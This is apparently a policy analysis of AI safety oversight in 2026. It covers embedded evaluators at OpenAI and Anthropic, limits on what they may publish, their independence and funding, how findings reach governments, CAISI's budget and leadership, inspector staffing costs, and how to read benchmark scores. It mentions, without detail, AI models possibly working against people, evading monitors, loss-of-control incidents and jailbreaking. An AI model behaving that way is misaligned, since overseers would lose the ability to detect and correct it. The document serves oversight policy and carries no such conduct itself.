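| Records | Access equal to an employee's, by regulation | Access comparable to an employee's | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Duration | Permanent | Funding planned for five years | Four months |
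| Publication | The NRC publishes the reports | No settled standard | Apollo publishes after OpenAI has requested redactions |

OpenAI replied to NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the list. Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

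Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) presented the project as a step towards embedded evaluations. Apollo has since become more critical. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If that continues, Apollo may be unable to say whether OpenAI's models work against people or whether the safeguards would detect it. Transluce also said that it had less access than an employee.

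The access is still unusual. Apollo can examine code, training data and intermediate versions of models, including some that OpenAI hasn't released, and ask those versions its own questions. CAISI's agreements, by contrast, mainly provide access to models. But OpenAI and Apollo agreed in advance which models, periods and questions the work would cover, so Apollo is badly placed to find a problem that neither of them expected.

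#### Who may publish

Evaluators have won better publication terms in 2026. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal teams to approve METR's public post. After the trial in July and August, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published a broad summary, but could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Apollo can now tell readers when a redaction affects its conclusions, and OpenAI has agreed not to request redactions just because a finding is unfavourable.

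OpenAI still controls much of the supporting evidence. It can withhold material to protect security or intellectual property, or because sharing it is technically difficult. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless it can verify the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that her team had switched off a monitor for a week, then without a log or OpenAI's confirmation, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

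Anthropic and METR similarly shared control in their earlier arrangements. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 without payment, and that Anthropic could review and edit the summary while METR approved the final text. Anthropic has not yet shown how much Accenture will be able to publish.

#### Who pays

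On the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter calling for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the letter's minimum conditions were that frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings.

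Accenture does not meet the second condition. Anthropic (2025) had announced the previous December that the two companies were forming a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture professionals would receive training on Claude. A harsh report on Anthropic could therefore damage a product that Accenture helps to sell. Anthropic is also paying for the evaluation directly. It justified this by citing the urgency of the work, and said that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources.

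METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, and it was discussing a role at Anthropic that METR would fund. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, still questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Zvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. That suggests some independence, but Goodfire's main job at OpenAI is to help the company's own researchers.

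### How findings might reach a government

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is publicly known to have given its evaluators a confidential way to report to any government. Anthropic writes that its evaluators can report incidents, but that no standards yet exist for how they should report their findings. OpenAI's evaluators report to the company, and most also publish. Unless someone shares more in private, officials read the same redacted reports as the public, and read them later than the company does.

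Those reports can still help officials work out what to ask for. Before October 22, an FTC official who wanted to know about flaws in OpenAI's monitoring would have had to write a broad request and hope it covered the right files. Now the agency can name a 61-page report and the two organisations that wrote it. California sued OpenAI in November over incidents the Attorney General called a "loss of control", and the state's lawyers could demand the same document. The European Commission could also ask for the report if it needed it to check compliance with the AI Act.

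A confidentiality agreement generally doesn't excuse an evaluator from answering a valid subpoena. Companies know this, so they may prefer to hear the worst findings aloud rather than in writing, or to keep evaluators away from subjects that could end up in court.

An evaluator who warned officials before they demanded information would take a legal risk. Apollo's chief executive has testified to the US Senate about misaligned AI, but testimony to Congress is poorly suited to disclosing a client's confidential records. SB 53's whistleblower rules leave out contractors, so they would not protect the evaluator.

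Leicht would fill this gap by letting embedded evaluators communicate directly with federal agencies. If something looked wrong, the White House could ask a company to let the evaluators investigate, and if they saw an imminent danger, they could call someone with the power to intervene. He proposes that the administration simply announce that it wants this, because companies preparing to go public are unlikely to refuse.

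An informal understanding that evaluators may call officials could start much sooner than a new law, and might have given officials an early warning about Astra in August. But it wouldn't protect an evaluator if the company objected to the call, or give the evaluator a way to insist if the official ignored it. Contracts could fix part of this now. A company could agree to let evaluators report certain findings, such as a containment failure or a theft of model weights, to a named agency without its permission.

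### Objections to putting outsiders in the room

#### Security

Besides the risk of spies, AI companies worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, according to the Reuters report carried by CNA. An inspector who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic would know secrets about each company that the other would pay a lot to learn.

Companies can reduce the danger by keeping evaluators on site and on company devices, as OpenAI did in July. Inspectors also don't need every secret. They should be able to read logs of what a model did, for example, without seeing the algorithm that trained it. The companies are in a weak position to object too strongly, given their own security. In December, EconoTimes ran a headline, citing the Financial Times, that described the systems of both Anthropic and OpenAI as "highly vulnerable" to hackers working for foreign states. A government inspector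 who noticed such weaknesses could bring in agencies that know how those hackers work.

#### Capture by the host

People who work beside a company's staff tend to adopt its point of view. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the finance professor David Beim reviewed the culture of bank supervision at the New York Federal Reserve. One official told him that within three weeks of starting the job, he had seen colleagues adopt the bank's point of view. Examiners may also hope for a job at the bank they supervise, so federal law makes senior examiners wait a year after leaving before they can work there.

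Regulators try to prevent capture by moving inspectors between sites, sending visiting teams to check their work, and examining the same subject at several companies at once. Moving inspectors regularly works less well for AI, because it spreads secrets between competitors and wastes knowledge of systems that take months to learn. Comparisons across companies seem more promising. If one company's evaluators reported far fewer incidents than those at other companies, a central team could investigate why.

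Leicht admits that evaluators could become too friendly with the companies, but expects the problem to shrink once the government requires their presence, because companies could no longer choose not to invite a critic back. This is persuasive for evaluators who might go easy on a company to protect their income or access, but a requirement would do little to prevent friendships with staff. The Davis-Besse case also suggests that inspectors with no such incentive can miss a serious problem because they have come to accept it as normal.

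#### Expertise

Leicht would use private evaluators mainly because the government does not have enough people who can do the work. He also expects a safety team to talk more freely to researchers it knows, and expects that a Slack channel "would go quiet" if officials joined it. Private organisations can also hire faster and would survive a fight between departments over who controls AI policy.

Evaluators are few, and the most experienced already work for several companies. Their methods are also immature. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results become less reliable as testers move from a single model to groups of agents, and called the situation "a mess" (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Weak tests strengthen the case for placing inspectors inside a company, where they can read what agents did in normal work and question the staff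 who saw it. But they also mean that inspectors will often have to report judgements that the company can plausibly dispute.

#### State power over a private company

Some Chinese technology companies already have political officials inside them. In 2021, for example, a state-backed fund took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese business and appointed one of its three directors. Leicht considers placing government inspectors in American laboratories too similar to this arrangement, and wants private evaluators to act as intermediaries between officials and companies.

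An official with daily access to a company's internal messages could look for political criticism as easily as for missing logs, and the administration's treatment of Anthropic makes this a real danger. Private evaluators who act on informal requests from the White House would not remove the danger and might make it harder to see. Unlike an informal arrangement, a statute could specify what inspectors may look at, forbid them to pass on material unrelated to safety, and let the company complain to a court.

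The legal basis would also be harder to create than it was for nuclear power. The owner of a nuclear plant accepts inspectors as a condition of its operating licence, but frontier developers need no licence. Since 1978 the Supreme Court has generally required a warrant when a business refuses to admit an inspector, with exceptions for a few closely regulated industries. Congress would probably have to pass a law to create resident inspection, and the companies could then challenge that law in court.

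### How many inspectors five companies would need

Suppose Congress did want inspectors at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The number depends mostly on how many posts each company needs:

staff = 5 × (posts per company ÷ share of time available) + central staff

Assume that leave, training and preparation take up a fifth of each inspector's time, so 12 posts require 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15 people. Assume also that a central office needs one person for every three inspectors to run independent tests, handle legal questions and compare the companies, and that each person costs $500,000 a year, including pay, secure offices and equipment, but not computing power for large tests.

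| | Posts per company | Inspectors at five companies | Central staff | Total | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4 | 25 | 8 | 33 | $17 million |
| Medium | 12 | 75 | 25 | 100 | $50 million |
| Large | 24 | 150 | 50 | 200 | $100 million |

The small version has two and a half times as many inspectors per company as a nuclear site's usual minimum. They could read incident logs and attend important meetings, but would struggle to follow several training runs at once. The medium version has 15 inspectors at each company, which is at the lower end of the range for the Federal Reserve's teams at the largest banks in 2014. Two or three inspectors could be assigned to each of five areas: training, internal use, monitoring, security and interviews. The large version makes sense only if inspectors also repeat many of the company's tests.

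The pay may be too low, because anyone who can find a hidden flaw in a frontier company's monitoring could earn far more working there. Doubling the cost per person would bring the medium version to $100 million a year. Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest at least $400 million a year in their own programme, so money is a weak objection. Hiring 100 qualified people would be much harder than finding the money, and a government could reasonably start with the small version at the two or three companies with the most capable models.

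In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, raised the question of who would pay for inspections. Nuclear and bank regulators charge the industry fees, and the companies that pay do not choose their inspectors. AI evaluators have no such arrangement. If inspections cost $50 million a year and five frontier developers split the bill equally, each would owe $10 million.

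## What happens to the information inside government

Officials can receive accurate information about a frontier model and still make no use of it. To use it, they have to store it safely, have experts work out what it means, and get the experts' conclusions to someone with the authority to act on them.

When the US government blocked Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, it had plenty of information about them. CAISI seems to have tested them only days earlier, and its director, Chris Fall, had reportedly received a briefing on their capabilities. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, those evaluations had little influence on the decision, even though the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, formally made it.

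| Step | What has to happen | Where it has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Officials record the information and protect it | OpenAI's notice of the Australian breach went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day |
| Technical reading | Experts work out what it implies | CAISI's staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of spring 2026 |
| Passing on | The result reaches an agency that can act | The Australian agency took four days after reading the notice to tell the country's cyber intelligence service |
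| Decision | Someone with authority weighs the evidence | US officials blocked Anthropic's models with little regard to CAISI's tests |

### CAISI's money, leaders and reports

CAISI has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington but very little money. Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 budget year, according to text quoted by Federal Budget IQ. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026) puts this at about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer added half of a two-year federal loan, for a total of $15 million, and found that UK AISI still had almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. If each employee cost $500,000 a year, the figure assumed above for an inspector, $10 million would pay for 20 people and leave nothing for computing.

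Transformer noted that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This is weak evidence about the quality of CAISI's work, because the companies decide what to put in the cards and CAISI may have sent them findings in confidence.

CAISI's leadership changed three times in 2026. Collin Burns led it for only days in April. Fall replaced him but resigned in July. Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent agency, NIST, then became acting director. The Commerce Department gave no reason for Fall's departure, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman*. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the department that public reporting indicated the White House had forced out Burns and Fall. CAISI still had no permanent director in early November.

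In June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while agencies put Executive Order 14409 into effect, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. Some officials saw this as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say over testing. They complained that the executive order had assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

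CAISI still published some of its work. In July it released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and a joint study with UK AISI of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. Khanna complained that its recent assessments of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, although the administration, in its AI Action Plan, had told CAISI to study both. Outsiders mainly lack CAISI's view of the American models it tests before release.

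Even within government, many officials lack information about what frontier AI companies can do. A public report is the easiest way to inform the rest of government, because a state emergency office or a bank regulator can read it without having a security clearance or knowing whom to ask.

### Closer to the White House

In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relayed a report by The Information. They would answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement was informal.

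Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage CAISI about six months before the October report. If so, Cairncross was already one of its managers when he told it to stop publishing.

Critics fear that officials could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows privacy, civil rights and consumer protection. Others expect that being closer to the president would bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. In June, CAISI's place in the Commerce Department did not get its findings heard, which gives this view some support.

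Britain's experience suggests that an agency can be close to political leaders and still publish. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, was also the prime minister's AI adviser when Transformer compared UK AISI with CAISI in July. The American arrangement is more worrying because it is informal and CAISI's reports on American models are secret. If someone in the White House asked CAISI to soften a finding, no outsider could compare the original with the revised version.

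### Why information stays where it is

California's SB 53 makes it easier for the state to tell the federal government about an incident than about a risk that might lead to one. The state may share incident reports with its legislature, the governor and the federal government, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The law gives no such permission for companies' summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, and it allows only state employees with a specific need to know to see those summaries.

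Arnold and Llerena find these limits confusing, because assessments of internal models are perhaps the most likely source of information relevant to national security, and states often lack the expertise to act on that information. But the limits protect details of products that competitors haven't seen, and a company would probably write a vaguer summary if it expected several agencies to read it.

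Classification protects test questions and intelligence sources, but it also keeps findings from people who could use them. Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA's director decide when to share classified assessments with developers and researchers, as Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, noted in a letter to the White House (Budd 2026). CAISI leads the government's unclassified evaluations, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but a finding can become classified once someone checks it against classified information. Few state officials hold clearances, so California could send a report to Washington and never learn what federal experts concluded.

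Secrecy rules don't explain every failure to share. In August Senator Mark Warner and four fellow Democrats wrote to the administration to ask about its policy on limiting access to advanced models. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Warner's office, describes him as vice chair of the Senate intelligence committee. He regularly receives classified briefings, so the administration could have told him its policy without publishing anything.

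The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but agencies can withhold trade secrets and confidential business information, and another law makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose such information without authorisation. These rules reassure companies that competitors can't get their test results by filing a request. The exemption doesn't stop one federal agency from informing another, but it makes it hard for journalists to find out whether officials ignored a warning.

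In the European Union, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to keep companies' confidential information secure. The Commission can exchange such information with other countries under confidentiality agreements, as Arnold and Llerena note. But the article refers to "regulatory authorities", and CAISI doesn't regulate anyone, so the United States might have to nominate a different agency. Without a confidentiality agreement, a company could reasonably fear that a foreign government would pass on what the company had told the Commission.

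Sharing information would also help officials check what companies tell them. If a company described an internal model differently to the Commission and to California, neither would notice unless they compared the two accounts.

Confidentiality matters most where disclosure is voluntary, because a company that distrusts the recipient can stop talking. Even when the law requires disclosure, the company has some control over how much detail it gives. A reasonable compromise would let officials share reports with other officials bound by the same duty of secrecy.

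Cybersecurity agencies already label documents to show how widely recipients may share them. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is labeled for unrestricted sharing. A company could label two parts of an incident report differently, so that a short warning reached every agency while the technical details stayed with one.

### From a test score to a level of risk

Officials can also misjudge correct data. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model appeared potentially more robust than other Chinese open-weight models against jailbreaking, in which a user words a request to get past the safeguards. The tests measured only resistance to such prompts. However well the model scored, anyone can download it, run it on their own computers and get around its safeguards there. CAISI gave this warning in the same summary, but an official who received only the score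 would have missed it and might conclude that GLM-5.2 was safer to have in circulation.

The assessment also shows that how far China is behind depends on the ability measured. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and similar in hacking to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, it was about six months behind in general and four months behind in hacking. An official who planned cyber defences around the general figure would have expected Chinese models to match Claude Opus 4.6's hacking abilities two months later than they did.

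CAISI plots overall ability on a scale where 400 more points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

Suppose a new model scores 400 points higher than the last one. On a task that the old model solved half the time, the odds of success rise from 1:1 to 10:1, so the success rate rises from 50 to 91 percent. On a task that the old model solved 1 percent of the time, the success rate rises only to about 9 percent.

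The smaller rise could be the more dangerous one. If the harder task is breaking into a power company and an attacker can make 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success rises from about 40 percent to 99 percent. Real attempts are not independent, and the company might notice the first one, so the risk also depends on the company's defences, which the score does not measure.

Car safety regulators have an easier job because they can compare crash test results with national standards. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher, told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act, even when they book a flight. A tester who checks only whether the booking is right can miss a serious mistake the agent made while booking it.

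Without a standard, even good evidence may not lead to a consistent decision. In *What Should Be Done*, a June essay prompted by the GPT-5.6 restrictions, Dean Ball argued that the administration did not seem to know what would make it comfortable with a broad release. Ball, who was about to join OpenAI and so had an interest in the matter, predicted that officials would refuse every request until they had a standard. But they approved GPT-5.6 without one twelve days later, before the framework was finished.

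Ball also relayed reports that CAISI's staff had been under a stop-work order for much of the time since Mythos Preview appeared, and could not talk to other agencies. But the Wall Street Journal and Transformer both reported that CAISI was still testing models, so the order may have ended by then or covered only some of the work.

The agencies are trying to improve how they interpret results. Their October guidance lists a method for scoring incident severity as future work. NIST is also taking comments until February 22, 2027, on draft practices for measuring "uplift", or how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. Uplift is closer to what officials need to know than a model's score when it works alone.

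Some uncertainty will remain no matter how good the tests become. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today might take between 1.7 × 10^24 and 3.3 × 10^25 a year from now. Even an official who knew the size of every planned training run couldn't say when a much smaller company could build an equally dangerous model.

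### The risks of knowing more

The Congressional Research Service has warned that as the government learns more, there is more to steal. Federal agencies have lost valuable records before. In 2015 the government's personnel office disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people.

Executive Order 14409 also created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to collect information about AI-related threats and software vulnerabilities. A list of unfixed flaws would be very useful to an attacker. The Congressional Research Service found that the order relied on existing budgets and that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse. It was therefore unclear who would pay to run and protect it.

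Agencies can reduce the danger by collecting less. They can examine the most sensitive material at the company and keep only their conclusions. The EU's AI Act requires authorities to delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. Deletion has a drawback, because old test records can help investigators work out when a problem began.

The government may also want to use what it learns. The NSA, which helps decide which models need review, both defends American computer networks and spies on foreign ones. If a model finds a flaw in widely used software, the agency has a reason to keep the flaw secret. The government has a process, made public in 2017, for deciding whether to tell the software's maker about a flaw or keep it for intelligence work. Officials consider each flaw individually, so a model that finds thousands could overwhelm the process.

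Officials can also use what they know to help or harm particular companies. They have already helped decide which organisations got early access to new models. Transformer described the decision to block Anthropic's models as the result of a struggle among people close to the president, including several business leaders. There is no public evidence that anyone used CAISI's findings to punish Anthropic, but because those findings are secret, outsiders cannot tell how much of the decision was about security.

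Officials could also use early knowledge to make money. One who learns that a developer's next model is far better than expected, or that the government is about to restrict it, could trade shares in the developer's suppliers or competitors. A 2012 law confirms that the ban on insider trading applies to federal employees. Enforcing the ban will become more important when the developers themselves list on the stock market.

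Arbitrary decisions may also leave the government knowing less. In their August letter, the senators warned that the administration's unpredictable approach would encourage customers to adopt Chinese open-weight models, according to MeriTalk. CAISI evaluated one such model, GLM-5.2, only after its release, when a warning could no longer prevent anything.

### Proposals to make the information count

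Several proposals would give CAISI a firmer legal basis. No law currently sets out its duties, so an administration can change or ignore them. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee considered in late June, would write CAISI's existing role into law and authorise $20 million. A House budget rule prevented the committee from authorising more. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would authorise $100 million. Under either bill, Congress would have to provide the money in a separate spending law.

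The draft would also move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. Some lawmakers have considered the Departments of Energy, Defense or State instead, because Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with safety. The Energy Department has supercomputers and long experience keeping secrets. But a move to a security department would probably make it harder for CAISI to publish, and moving the understaffed agency would interrupt its work.

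OpenAI also wants a stronger CAISI. The company may value competent testers. According to the Wall Street Journal, developers may also worry that national security officials would judge their models too risky and delay them. Congress can reasonably take OpenAI's advice on funding while making sure the companies do not choose the tests.

In June, CAISI's findings from testing the models had little influence, and more money would not have changed that. De Mooy proposes that every review end in one of a few defined outcomes, such as release, release with conditions or a limited delay, with a written explanation based on published standards. If that explanation also had to address CAISI's findings, officials could still overrule the testers, but they would have to record why.

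Members of both parties want more of this information made public. Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". Warner and his colleagues requested an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary. That format would suit CAISI's assessments too. CAISI could publish the general level of a model's abilities and the limits of the test, and keep the details of which systems the model broke into, and how, in the annex.

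De Mooy also proposes that the government send Congress unclassified summaries and promptly announce any restriction on a model. If it failed to report, it would have to notify Congress or an inspector general, an official who investigates an agency from within. If it kept missing reports, its authority to run the reviews would expire unless Congress renewed it.
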